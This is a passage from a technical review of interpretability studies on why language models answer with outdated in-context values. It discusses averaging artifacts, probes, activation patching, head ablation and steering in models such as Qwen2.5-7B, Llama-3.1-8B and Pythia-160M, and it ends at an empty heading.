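Old values may also have systematic advantages. If Qwen had been equally likely to return each of the eight old values in Guo and colleagues' overwriting task, the most recent one would have accounted for 12.5% of its old-value errors. It accounted for 72 of 164, or 44%. Random noise on equal scores cannot produce that pattern, so the most recent old value must have had an advantage somewhere in the computation.

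Finally, dilution can let another part of the model override the head's answer. Suppose a head adds ten times each value's attention weight to that value's logit. With one old value, the current value leads by about 9 points, and with 31 it leads any single old value by about 3.7. If another component added 5 points to the old value "Napolitano", the model would still answer "Mattarella" with the short list but would switch to "Napolitano" with the long one, even though the head's attention would peak at Mattarella in both cases.

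### Averaging across answers

In another example, four wrong runs each strongly favor one of five candidate values. Each run gives 0.90 to a different old value and 0.025 to each of the other four candidates.

| | Old value 1 | Old value 2 | Old value 3 | Old value 4 | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.900 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Run 2 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
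| Run 3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Run 4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.025 |

The average is flat across the old values, although none of the four runs was. The bottom row would be the same if each run had given 0.244 to every old value.

The dip at the current value is easy to see here but would be hard to see in a list of 32 values. If each wrong run gave 0.90 to one of the 31 old values and split the rest equally among the other values, the old values would average about 0.03 each and the current value 0.003. On a plot tall enough to show the correct runs' peak of 0.90, both would look close to zero.

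Averaging does not flatten the peak for correct runs because they all return the same position, the last one. Suppose that in every run, correct or wrong, the answered value's logit is 10 points above those of all other candidates. The average over correct runs then has a 10-point peak at the current value. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over 31 old values, each old value is only 0.3 points above the current value in the average over wrong runs. Averaging the two groups separately therefore makes one peak about thirty times as high as the other, even though the answered value led by 10 points in every run.

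Sorting can have the same effect on attention. If certain heads largely determine which value the model copies, selecting runs with the right answer also selects runs in which those heads attended more to the right value. A peak in those runs is not evidence that attention tracks correctness in general.

Averaging probably accounts for much of the published flatness in Qwen's logits, because Qwen is often confident when it is wrong. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, all other tokens together have 0.1, so the answer's logit must exceed every other token's by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, and the logits in that run are not flat. Qiao and colleagues' description also suggests this, since they write that on errors the logit advantage is "dispersed across different candidates" instead of settling on one wrong value.

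However, some of Qwen's wrong answers were not in the list. In those runs the peak lies on a token outside the 32 candidates, and the candidates may have had nearly equal logits. Llama was less confident than Qwen, so its candidates could more often have had nearly equal logits, but its answers were also more scattered, so averaging would flatten its curves more.

Qiao and colleagues plot a distribution of logits for each candidate, which preserves more information than a mean. If the wrong answers were spread evenly across the old values, each old value would have a high logit in about one run in 31, which would appear as a thin tail at the top of its distribution. But the plots do not link scores from the same run, so a reader cannot tell whether one candidate was far ahead in each run or several were high together.

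Hidden-state similarity is ambiguous in the same way. The upward slope in Qwen's last layers could mean that the model has roughly located the answer. But averaging runs with sharp peaks at the 27th, 29th and 31st values would also produce such a slope, even though each run had precisely located a wrong value.

### Averaging across heads and tokens

An average within a single run can also hide a peak. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that copy information from a long text. They hid a sentence in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, asked the model about it, and recorded which token each head attended to most as the model wrote the answer. A head copies a token when the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same as the one the model writes. Its *retrieval score* is the fraction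 of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each model. Between 45% and 73% of the heads never copied anything, and only 3% to 6% had a retrieval score above 0.1. When they disabled the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the task fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads lowered the scores much less.

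The heads that copy also change from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama model that Qiao and colleagues examined, were copying at any one step. On average, then, at least 19 of the 32 layers contained no copying head. Over a whole answer, 238 heads copied at least once. Of the heads that copied at either of two consecutive tokens, only about 28% copied at both.

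An average over all the heads in a layer can therefore point to the wrong value. Suppose two of a layer's 32 heads are copying, and each puts 0.90 of its attention on the current value. The other 30 do unrelated work, and each puts 0.10 on the first value in the list and 0.01 on each of the others. The layer's average is then about 0.07 for the current value and 0.09 for the first, so the first value is the most attended candidate even though both copying heads attend most to the current one. If the model answered correctly, the match rate between attention and answers would count this layer as a mismatch.

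Qiao and colleagues also average over heads with the same number in different layers, which dilutes a specialized head even more. In Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues identify head 1 in layer 22 as one of the heads important for updates. The average for "head 1" combines it with head 1 of the 27 other layers. If the layer 22 head gives 0.90 to the current value and the others each give 0.01, the average is about 0.04.

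Measuring only the known copying heads would avoid some of this dilution, but a head that reliably copies a value assigned once may not attend more to the latest of several values. Guo and colleagues ranked Qwen's heads by how often they copied a value that the prompt had assigned only once, then by how much of their attention to a fact's values went to the latest one. Only two of the top eight heads in the second ranking were among the top sixteen in the first, and across all heads the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.021).

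The choice of heads can also be circular. Lin and colleagues count a head as copying only if the token it attends to most is the one the model writes. If an experimenter used a similar rule to choose heads from the runs being studied, those heads would by definition attend most to the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Choosing the heads on separate prompts avoids this.

Values with several tokens cause a different problem. Qiao and colleagues average the logits of a candidate's tokens, and their example lists contain words such as "slavered" and "teletype", which a model may well split. If the two tokens of "Mattarella" have logits of 20 and 2 when the model chooses the first token, and those of "Napolitano" have logits of 16 and 6, both names average 11. But the model will begin writing "Mattarella", because only the first tokens matter at that point. Attention has a similar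 problem, since averaging over a three-token name removes two thirds of the peak of a head that copies only the first token.

The exact position of the measurement also matters. Qiao and colleagues measure at the start of the value in the output. The model chooses the value's first token at the position just before it. At the token's own position, the model has already made its choice and the hidden state contains that token, so a measurement there would probably favour the answered value even if there had been a near-tie one step earlier. A difference of one position in the code could therefore hide a near-tie that was present when the model chose.

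### Measurements on single runs

Separating close contests from averaging effects requires numbers from each run before anyone combines them. One is the *entropy* of the candidates' shares p_i:

H = −(sum of p_i × ln p_i over all candidates i)

The effective number of candidates the model is still considering is exp(H). Each of the four wrong runs in the example has an H of 0.46, or 1.6 effective candidates. The average of their distributions has an entropy of 1.47, or 4.3 effective candidates out of five. The difference between the entropy of the average and the average entropy, here 1.0, measures how much flatness averaging has added. It would be zero if all four runs had the same distribution.

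Attention weights first need rescaling so that the candidates' shares add up to 1, because heads often place much of their weight on the first token of the prompt, and that weight is unrelated to the conflict between values. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern when models invented answers. Cosine similarities are not shares, so for these an experimenter could record how far the highest similarity in each run is above the average of the others.

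Entropy does not show who is winning. With 31 old values and Δ = 3, the effective number of candidates is about 16, yet the current value has 20 times the weight of any other. The *score margin* fills this gap:

margin = current value's score − highest score of any old value

The margin has to use the strongest old value, because an average over the old values can hide one that scores higher than the current value. If the current value scores 3, one old value scores 4 and thirty others score 0, the current value is 2.9 points above the average old value but 1 point below the strongest. Guo and colleagues measured this margin in two heads of a small model, Pythia-160M, and found that it was positive on average for correct answers and negative for old-value errors.

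It also helps to align the runs by the value the model returned, rather than by position in the list, before averaging the signal. Sharp peaks on different old values will then coincide instead of being averaged away, while runs in which several values have nearly equal signals will still look flat. If the model always writes the highest-scoring token, the logits must peak at the answer, so only the height of that peak is informative. For attention and hidden states, the presence of a peak is informative too.

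Together, the three measurements distinguish several ways a run can end in an old-value error. For each, the table gives the attention pattern to expect in the heads that select the value.

| What happened in the run | Entropy | Margin of the current value | Attention to the answered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another component overrode a diluted lead | High | Positive | Below that of the current value |
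| An old value narrowly won a close contest | High | Slightly negative | Slightly above the rest |
| One old value dominated | Low | Strongly negative | Far above the rest |

Qiao and colleagues' plots of 100 individual runs per model provide part of this information. In the layers with high match rates, the most attended candidate often coincides with the answer, which suggests that the peak moves with the answer from run to run, as the averaging explanation requires. But a candidate with 0.04 of the attention, just ahead of another with 0.03, gets the same mark as one with 0.90, so the marks don't show whether an old value received slightly more attention than the other candidates or much more.

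## Changed preferences: the correct value can be read from a wrong run

A model may still encode the current value when its confidence signals don't distinguish it from older ones. Guo and colleagues used a linear probe to look for the current value in dialogues where a user keeps changing a preference. The probe usually recovered it, even when the model had answered with an old value.

### The dialogues

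The core of their benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory, is a set of 1,200 dialogues about three preferences: music genre, meal style and learning style. Each preference has seven possible values. The user states a preference, changes it one to six times, changes other preferences along the way, and finally asks for the current value. In one example, the user says that visual learning works best and later switches to reading, but Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual".

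GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences, but a program inserted the values and set their order, so the correct answer does not depend on a model's judgment. Another program sorted each reply by the value it contained. Qwen gave the current value in 471 dialogues, an old value in 589, a value belonging to a different preference in 76, and something else in 64. Its accuracy fell from 47.1% in dialogues with one old value to 31.7% in those with six.

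Many of these old-value errors are debatable. In half of the dialogues, the user remarks shortly before the question that they are "still thinking about" an old value while comparing options. A person could reasonably take this as a change of mind. These dialogues account for 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value errors. Guo and colleagues later reworded the remark so that the user says the old value was an earlier choice and is no longer current. Qwen's accuracy on this half then rose from 12.3% to 62.5%, and GPT-4o's from 79.7% to 98.5%.

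Qwen still returned an old value in 25.5% of the reworded dialogues, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of its errors. It also returned old values more often when they were mentioned closer to the question. In 600 pairs of dialogues with identical messages, Guo and colleagues moved the mention of an explicitly outdated value from at least 20 messages before the question to at most eight. The share of dialogues in which Qwen answered with the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o never gave it in either position.

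### Which values the wrong answers return

In the simpler overwriting task, almost all of Qwen's errors were old values, usually the most recent old value. That value accounted for all 54 old-value errors when there were two old values, and for 92 of 113 when there were four. GPT-4o made seven errors with 64 old values, and each was one of the two most recent. On Qiao and colleagues' lists, Llama-3.1-8B's errors tended towards the beginning, so the bias towards recent old values depends on the model or the task.

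Old-value errors are also much rarer in some other tests. Guo and colleagues checked two existing benchmarks in which objects or people change location, and found that 25.9% of wrong answers on one and 1.4% on the other exactly matched an earlier state. The answer format also has a large effect. On a separate set of 783 preference questions, Qwen was right about 70% of the time in both formats tested, but old values made up 82.1% of its errors in free answers and 29.4% in multiple choice.

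GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often failed on the warehouse and software-build logs, which are hard for a different reason. Each operation cycles the contents of two, three or four of the 16 slots, and the model must work out what one slot contains after 2,048 operations. The difficulty is in working through the moves, since both models were always right when the prompt listed the final contents.

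Thirteen of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had previously been in the slot, but with only 16 items and hundreds of moves, almost any wrong item will have been there at some point. These answers are therefore weak evidence of the same error as answering "visual". In one failed run, Opus traced the item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then got a single move wrong. This slip in a long calculation gives little reason to think that an old value outcompeted the current one. The weights of these models are not public, so Guo and colleagues could not examine their hidden states, and the internal evidence comes from much smaller models on much easier tasks.

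### Training the probe

The probe takes the hidden state at the answer position after the last layer, which is layer 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Guo and colleagues rescale each number in this state to have the same average and spread across the training dialogues, then train the probe to give the current value a high probability among the 21 values. They divide the dialogues into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been the test group, so that they never test the probe on dialogues it has learned from. As a control, they randomly reassign the correct labels among the dialogues and retrain the probe.

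The table gives the main results. The last two rows compare old-value errors with correct answers after adjusting for prompt length. The last row concerns attention, which the next part of this section explains.

| Measurement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe probability of the current value, old-value errors | 84.8% | 82.2% |
| Average probe probability of the current value, errors naming another preference's value | 86.5% | 86.3% |
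| Probe probability: errors minus correct answers | −7.5 points | −7.3 points |
| Share of attention on old values: errors minus correct answers | +19.4 points | +1.2 points |

With shuffled labels, the probe gave the current value only 3.2% to 6.4%. This is a weak control because shuffling also removes information that is easy to find. The final question names the preference, so a probe using only that information could narrow 21 values to seven and would give the current value about 14%. A probe that could also tell which values the user had mentioned, but not which was current, would average about 29% across the dialogues. The actual figures are far above 29%, so the hidden state must contain something that separates the current value from the old ones.

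Over all 1,200 dialogues, the value with the highest probe probability was correct 91.2% of the time for Qwen, whose own answers were correct 39% of the time. The probe can therefore identify the correct value on this task. Its probability is less useful for warning that an answer is wrong, because the average difference between right and wrong answers is seven points, which leaves a lot of room for overlap.

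The current value is harder to recover in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. Guo and colleagues cut its conversations off at several points and asked the same question each time. In runs where the model finally answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 0.81 just after the update but only 0.35 at the end of the conversation. With shuffled labels, the average was at most about 0.22, so the later text had made the current value harder to read without removing it completely.

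### Attention in the same dialogues

For each attention head at the answer position, Guo and colleagues added up the attention on the old values and on the current value, and calculated

old-value share = attention on old values / (attention on old values + attention on current value)

A head that gives 3% of its attention to old values and 1% to the current one has an old-value share of 75%, even though 96% of its attention goes elsewhere. In Qwen, the average share over all heads was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers (95% interval 17.9 to 21.0), and the difference was largest in the late layers. In Llama, the average share was 1.2 points higher on old-value errors, but the interval (−0.5 to 2.8) includes zero.

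The probe results are therefore similar for the two models, but the attention results differ. Llama's errors could have a cause that attention weights don't reflect, or a few important heads could have shifted without visibly changing the average over all 1,024 heads.

The design of the dialogues may partly explain Qwen's difference. The ambiguous late remark appeared in 86% of the dialogues that ended in an old-value error but in only 16% of those that Qwen answered correctly, and adjusting for prompt length does not remove this imbalance. The remark mentions an old value again close to the question, which could attract attention whether or not it causes the error. But Llama received the same dialogues and made 634 old-value errors, so if the remark raised the share automatically, Llama should probably show a larger difference too.

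Guo and colleagues also compared each updated dialogue with one of equal length without a conflicting update. In all five models with reliable controls, the conflict shifted attention towards the old value, even when the model answered correctly. This shift indicates that the values conflict, but a monitor that treated it as a sign of error would raise many false alarms.

### An earlier version of the finding

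Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, described a similar gap as "know but don't tell". They gave models either 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier, or 30 documents of which only one contained the answer to a question. They trained a probe on each layer's hidden state at the last token to predict the position of the right pair or document. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every target position. On the identifier task, this probe was almost perfect, including on prompts that the model answered incorrectly.

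However, the probe's task was easier than the model's. The probe picked one position out of 100, while the model had to write out a 128-bit identifier, where a single wrong character made the answer wrong. Using the probe's best layer also favored the probe. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating information and quoting it are different abilities. Each identifier was also paired with only one other in the prompt, so the model never had to choose between an old and a current value. Guo and colleagues' result is stronger on these points because their probe recovers the value itself, from one fixed layer, with old values in the same prompt.

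Lu and colleagues also found that models answered more accurately when the position became readable in an earlier layer. This timing might therefore be a useful error signal, but they compared averages for different positions in the prompt, which does not show that timing separates right from wrong answers at the same position.

### What the probe may be reading

The probe learned from about 960 dialogues labeled with the correct answers, and the test dialogues used the same 21 values and the same kinds of sentences. In all of them, the current value is the one in the last explicit update. The probe could therefore succeed if the hidden state marked only which value appeared in the last update sentence, without recording which preference is valid. Cancelled updates would distinguish these two possibilities, but the 1,200 dialogues contain none, and neither do Qiao and colleagues' lists.

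Experiments on a related task show that a model may keep track of little before it is asked a question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used stories about seven boxes. Objects start in certain boxes, instructions then add, remove or move some of them, and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes at the last word of that sentence to determine whether each object was in the named box, and another set to determine which box each object was in.

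For objects mentioned in the story, the probes for the queried box reached nearly 90% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, where chance was about 50%. The probes for all boxes stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than updating a complete picture of the boxes as it reads.

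If Qwen and Llama handle preferences in the same way, the probe is reading what attention has just collected at the answer position, rather than an up-to-date record that the model maintained but didn't use. What attention collects may be a mixture of several values, with cues about where each one came from. A trained classifier could learn to pick the current value out of that mixture, even if the model's own output weights give an old value a higher score.

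*Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports another sign that models collect information only when they need it. When a model had to list three matching items, a probe could read the first item from the hidden state just before the answer began, but not the second or third. The hidden state at the answer position therefore does not contain every relevant item in the prompt, so the presence of the current value there in a wrong run needs an explanation.

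A stricter test keeps both candidate values the same and changes only which one is valid. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) did this with pairs of dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants. The dialogues in each pair differed only in a final cue that determined which value applied. Across eight models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe just before the model's reply picked the valid value only 51.0% to 59.1% of the time, where chance was 50%. Nonlinear probes did no better in the four models where they were tried.

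The probes were applied at different moments, so this result does not refute Guo and colleagues. In the preference dialogues, the question has already named the preference, while in the booking dialogues the model is about to write a whole database query and has not yet named the detail it will fill in, such as the price range. When Dokme and Heck supplied that name in a related test, a probe's accuracy at identifying the value rose from 18–31% to 62–94%. However, the probe in that test did not have to choose between an old and a current value. Nobody has yet shown that Guo and colleagues' probe would follow a change of cue when the values and their positions stay the same.

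The booking dialogues also show that a probe's failure is poor evidence that a model lacks information. On the cases that the probe got wrong, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and the two largest models still chose the valid value 76% to 82% of the time, so they evidently had the information in some form that the probe could not read.

### Readable information that the model does not use

Tang and colleagues' experiments on removal show most clearly that a model does not always use the information a probe can read from its hidden states. After an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect the removal from the hidden state at the word "jar", and even more accurately from the hidden state at the box number. Tang and colleagues then erased the directions the probe relied on, one position at a time, in 100 examples that the model had answered correctly. Erasing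 them at "jar" in the early layers brought the jar back into the model's answers, but erasing them at the box number did not.

The model therefore did not use the better record for removals. The record it did use marks the object as removed from everywhere, so Tang and colleagues predicted that models would leave out an object after being told to remove it from a box it wasn't in. For example, if a story puts a hat in Box 3 and then tells the model to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 84% of such stories, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Someone who had seen only the accurate probe at the box number would not have expected these mistakes.

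Other studies have also found information in a model's internal states that the model seems not to use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a type of recurrent network that solves puzzles such as mazes. Probes could read facts about the puzzle from the network's internal states, but deleting the directions the probes used had little effect, or about as much as deleting random ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studied facts learned in training, where a model may name a former office-holder because its training data did. It concludes that the models compare the competing holders and store the result in their hidden states, but do not use it to produce the answer.

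Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their probe does not establish that the unmodified model uses the current value. Their finding rules out one explanation of the errors, that nothing in the final hidden state distinguishes the current value from the old ones. Only interventions can test whether the model could easily have used that information.

### How a readable value can coexist with flat signals

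A probe recovers the current value with high confidence, even though Qiao and colleagues found flat similarity and logit curves on wrong answers. The two results are compatible because the methods measure the hidden state along different directions.

The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final hidden state by that token's output weights. The probe multiplies the same state by its own weights, which were trained for a different purpose. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that different weights can produce different answers from the same hidden state. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", an early training checkpoint of the small model Pythia-1B preferred the incorrect "is". With the same hidden state but the output weights from the end of training, the preference changed to the correct "are". The hidden state already contained the information,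 but the early output weights did not yet express it. This evidence comes from early training, so it does not explain errors in finished models, although they compute logits the same way.

An invented example with a three-number hidden state shows how all three measurements can differ. The state at the answer position is (5.1, 5.0, 0.5), and the third number is 0.5 whenever Mattarella is the current president and −0.5 whenever Napolitano is. The output weights are (1, 0, 0) for Napolitano and (0, 1, 0) for Mattarella, so their logits are 5.1 and 5.0. The logits are nearly equal, and the model wrongly answers Napolitano.

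Suppose the hidden states at the two names in the list are (6, 4, 0) for Napolitano and (4, 6, 0) for Mattarella. The answer position has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with both, because the third number is 0 for both names and adds nothing to either comparison. However, a probe trained on many labeled examples can learn to use the third number. If its weights on that number are 4 for Mattarella and −4 for Napolitano, its scores are 2 and −2, and it gives Mattarella a probability of 98%.

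The correct value can also be readable when the logits are not flat. If Napolitano's logit were 9 and Mattarella's 5, the model would be confidently wrong, but the probe would still give Mattarella 98% as long as the third number stayed at 0.5. This would fit Qwen's high confidence in many of its wrong answers.

We don't yet know whether the current value was readable in Qiao and colleagues' flat runs. Their lists had 31 old values, while the preference dialogues had at most six, and in Pythia-160M the value became harder to read as more text followed the update. Training the same kind of probe on the longer lists would answer the question, but it would need many more examples. Almost every list contains new words, and a probe with one set of weights per value can only recognize values seen in training. A probe that predicts the position of the current value, as Lu and colleagues' probes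 did, would not work on those lists, because the current value is always last and the probe could get every answer right without reading the hidden state.

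## Changed preferences: what alters the answer

In the preference dialogues, a probe could recover the current value from runs where the model answered incorrectly, and Qwen gave old values a larger share of its attention in those runs. Neither finding explains the errors. Extra attention to "visual" might cause the answer "visual", or something earlier in the computation might cause both. Guo and colleagues therefore changed parts of the models and measured the effect on the answers.

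No model went through all of these tests, and only some of the tests used the preference dialogues:

| Intervention | Models | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts of a failed run | Qwen2.5-7B | Synthetic lists of assignments |
| Removing attention heads | Pythia-160M | Short synthetic prompts |
| Repairing the update at different times | Pythia-160M | Conversations that continue after an update |
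| Steering towards the known answer | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Preference dialogues |
| Redirecting attention | Seven models from four families | Preference dialogues |

### Failed prompts and their successful counterparts

For component replacement, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts from their simple overwriting task that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly, and made a version of each that it answered correctly. In an invented example, the failed prompt contains the lines "code = 41", "code = 87" and "code = 23" and asks for the latest value of "code", while the successful version has "lamp = 41", "rope = 87" and "code = 23". The earlier lines now use other variable names of the same length, but the positions of the values, the last assignment and the question stay the same.

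*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the way an experimenter creates the contrasting run can affect the result. It recommends swapping words for comparable ones, as this renaming does.

Qwen succeeds on the second prompt because the renaming stops the old values from competing, so it doesn't have to choose among several values. The replacements can therefore locate the parts of the model involved in this competition, but they can't show how a model chooses the correct value when several do compete.

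As before, recovery measures how far a replacement moves the gap between the current and old values' logits from its level in the failed run (0%) towards its level in the successful run (100%). Negative recovery means the replacement shifts the gap further towards the old value than in the failed run.

### What the replacements restore in Qwen

| Part copied from the successful run | Average recovery |
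|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | −21.3% |
| Keys of all the values | 11.1% |
| Query at the answer position | 11.2% |
| Output of the attention heads (approximate) | 36.0% |
| Output of the late networks that process each position separately | 13.2% |

The high recovery in late layers is partly guaranteed, because the model computes its logits from the last hidden state at the answer position, and replacing that state would always recover 100%. The low recovery in early and middle layers is more informative. It suggests that the information separating the two runs has not yet reached the answer position at that depth, and that attention brings it there later. This interpretation assumes that the experiment replaced only the state at the answer position, which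 it almost certainly did, because replacing a whole early layer would reproduce the successful run from there on.

In the successful run, the old values' keys come from lines about other variables, so they match a question about "code" less well. Copying only these keys into the failed run restores about half of the gap, even though the old values remain in the prompt. Much of the old values' advantage therefore depends on how well their keys match the question.

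Copying the current value's key made the answer worse. Guo and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible reason is that the key partly reflects the lines before it. In the failed run, the current value is in the last of several lines about "code", and its key may mark it as an update. The successful run has only one line about "code", so its key has no update to mark. If this is right, the current value's original key was already helping, and the competing keys were the problem.

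Replacing all the keys at once recovered 11.1%, much less than the sum of the two separate effects, so the percentages in the table are not shares of one total.

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) also finds that keys matter for retrieval. In its prompts, one token follows another early on, and the model has to repeat the pair later. In hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers, restoring the key at the original position recovered more than restoring the value vector there, the query, or a key elsewhere. But the prompts never replaced one value with another.

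*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies updates that models usually handle correctly. Three boxes hold three objects, a sentence swaps the contents of two boxes, and the model says what one of them contains. Oh and Demberg shifted the queries or the keys in certain heads to point to a different box. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the keys moved the logits 2.92 points towards the wrong object, while shifting the queries moved them 0.83 points, less than a random change did. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting the queries had a slightly larger effect than shifting the keys. The importance of keys in Qwen's errors may therefore not carry over to every model family.

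### Replacements in smaller models

Karim and colleagues matched their prompts differently. Both prompts assigned the same values in the same places, but the filler text in the failed prompt repeated a competing value twelve times. They copied the output of one layer's attention, or of its position-wise network, from the successful run into the failed one. The best single attention layer recovered 18% of the gap in Qwen2.5-3B, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B and 36% in Gemma-2-2B. They reported results only for the last eight layers of each model, so the experiment doesn't show that late layers matter more than early ones.

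They conclude that late attention restores the correct value and that the late position-wise networks corrupt it. The measurements do not support the second claim. In Qwen's last layer, copying the network's output from the successful run into the failed one gave a recovery of −20%. The network therefore favoured the correct value less in the successful run than in the failed one, so this result is not evidence that the network caused the failure.

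Their tests of single heads are easier to interpret. They asked Gemma for the first of several values, which made the later ones wrong. Removing head 2 in layer 25 raised the correct value's logit by 0.51 relative to its competitor, while removing head 3 in layer 22 lowered it by 0.32. Heads in the same model can push the answer in opposite directions, and averaging over heads would hide this.

### Individual heads in Pythia-160M

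Guo and colleagues searched for such heads systematically in Pythia-160M, which has only 144. On 648 prompts with four old values, the model gave the correct answer 466 times and an old value 142 times. They ranked the heads on 43 matched pairs and tested the ranking on 53 others. Replacing the top twelve heads recovered 81% as much as replacing all 144. Head 10 in layer 8 contributed most, followed by head 2 in the same layer.

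The table compares these two heads on correct answers and old-value errors. The score margin is again the current value's attention score minus that of the strongest old value. The transmission margin measures how strongly the head would promote the current value over its strongest rival if it attended to the current value.

| Head and measurement | Correct answers | Old-value errors |
|---|---|---|
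| Head 10, score margin | 1.70 | −0.26 |
| Head 10, attention to the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Head 10, transmission margin | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Head 2, score margin | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| Head 2, attention to the current value | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Head 2, transmission margin | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When the model answers incorrectly, both heads attend less to the current value, but what they would copy from it hardly changes. The failure is therefore in where the heads attend.

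The two heads also show why it can be misleading to call a model's attention "flat". A margin of −0.26 means that head 10 favoured the strongest old value by only about 1.3 to 1, whereas the odds for head 2 were about 550 to 1. Examining only one head would therefore suggest either a near tie or a strong lean towards an old value, depending on the head. These are averages over 48 prompts, however, so even head 10 may have strongly favoured one value in many individual runs.

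Guo and colleagues then removed the heads that their ranking had identified as promoting old values. This corrected 28 of 73 held-out errors (38.4%), compared with an average of 8.7% for random sets of heads from the same layers. The difference is large, but the random sets varied widely, and 95% of them corrected between 0.8% and 29.9% of the errors. Most of the errors also remained after the selected heads were removed.

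Removing the heads that promoted the current value had almost no specific effect. It turned 4% of correct answers into old-value errors, compared with 3% for removing random heads. Those heads may still be important, because other heads may have compensated for their removal, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn.

Guo and colleagues traced the problem in head 2 to the parts of earlier layers that supply its keys. They selected eleven heads and one position-wise network in those layers and replaced their contributions to the key. This recovered 86% of the gap in head 2's attention scores and 75% of the gap in the answer scores, compared with 4% and 6% when they replaced the contributions of random parts. They note that the selected parts influence the key but do not necessarily encode the order of the assignments.

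The 75% is hard to reconcile with the ranking experiment, in which head 2 accounted for only 19% of the recovery from replacing all the heads. Changing a head's key can affect the answer only through that head's output. The two percentages probably have different baselines, so the 75% should not be read as three quarters of Pythia's errors.

### A repair that works only at first

Guo and colleagues also used Pythia-160M to test when the wrong answer becomes settled. They tried to repair failed conversations by copying in the update's key from a matching conversation that the model got right. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation came between them. Copying the query instead corrected 77% and 6%, respectively.

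A related measurement complicates the first figure. Of 121 failures tracked over time, the model favoured the old value immediately after the update in only 39. In the other 82, it still favoured the current value then and changed only after later text, so a question asked early would have needed no repair. But a control that copied each key onto itself corrected no errors, which suggests that the repair test used conversations that were already failing when the question came early.

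Later text cannot change a key that the model has already computed, so the repaired key was still in place at the end. But the later turns mentioned the old value again, and the repair did not affect the key of that new mention. The new mention could have caused the drop from 93% to 9% by adding another competitor. Repeating the test without it would show whether unrelated text has the same effect.

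Guo and colleagues conclude that, in either case, the model must not only get the update right once but keep selecting the current value through everything that follows. This conclusion is based on one very small model, because the larger ones made too few errors for the analysis. Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value once in 72 trials, and Llama-3.1-8B did so twice.

When larger models update a value correctly, they seem to do so late. In their box experiments, Oh and Demberg copied hidden states either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon just before the answer. Copying at the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect across the boxes. They infer that the models apply the swap mainly when they retrieve the answer, instead of storing a complete new arrangement as soon as they read about the swap.

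### Steering towards a known answer

If models settle the answer late, a late change might correct it. Guo and colleagues tested this in the preference dialogues by adding a vector to the hidden state at the answer position. They took the probe's weights for the current value and subtracted its weights for the competing value. With d as the resulting direction and h as the hidden state,

new hidden state = h + α × |h| × d / |d|

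The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the hidden state. At α = 0.4, the vector is 40% as long as the hidden state. Random vectors of the same length served as a control.

Steering the last layer at this strength produced the correct answer more often than random vectors did, by 35.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 70.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. The tests covered dialogues that the models had originally answered with an old value or another preference's value, 665 for Qwen and 722 for Llama. In a middle layer, steering towards the current value reduced the original kind of error barely more than a random change did.

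However, the experimenter needs to know the current value to choose the direction. Using the weights for a different value would presumably push the answer towards that value. The experiment therefore shows that a late change can control the answer, but not that the model can identify the correct value. It also doesn't show where the original mistake happened, because a large enough push at the end can override an error made at any earlier point.

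Some edits change what a model uses in its later computation, not only its output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trained models to write down the changing state of a simple system, then edited the internal representation of one written state. The models applied the next operation to the edited state. Steering in the last layer can't pass this kind of test because no later layer works with the edited state.

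### Redirecting attention

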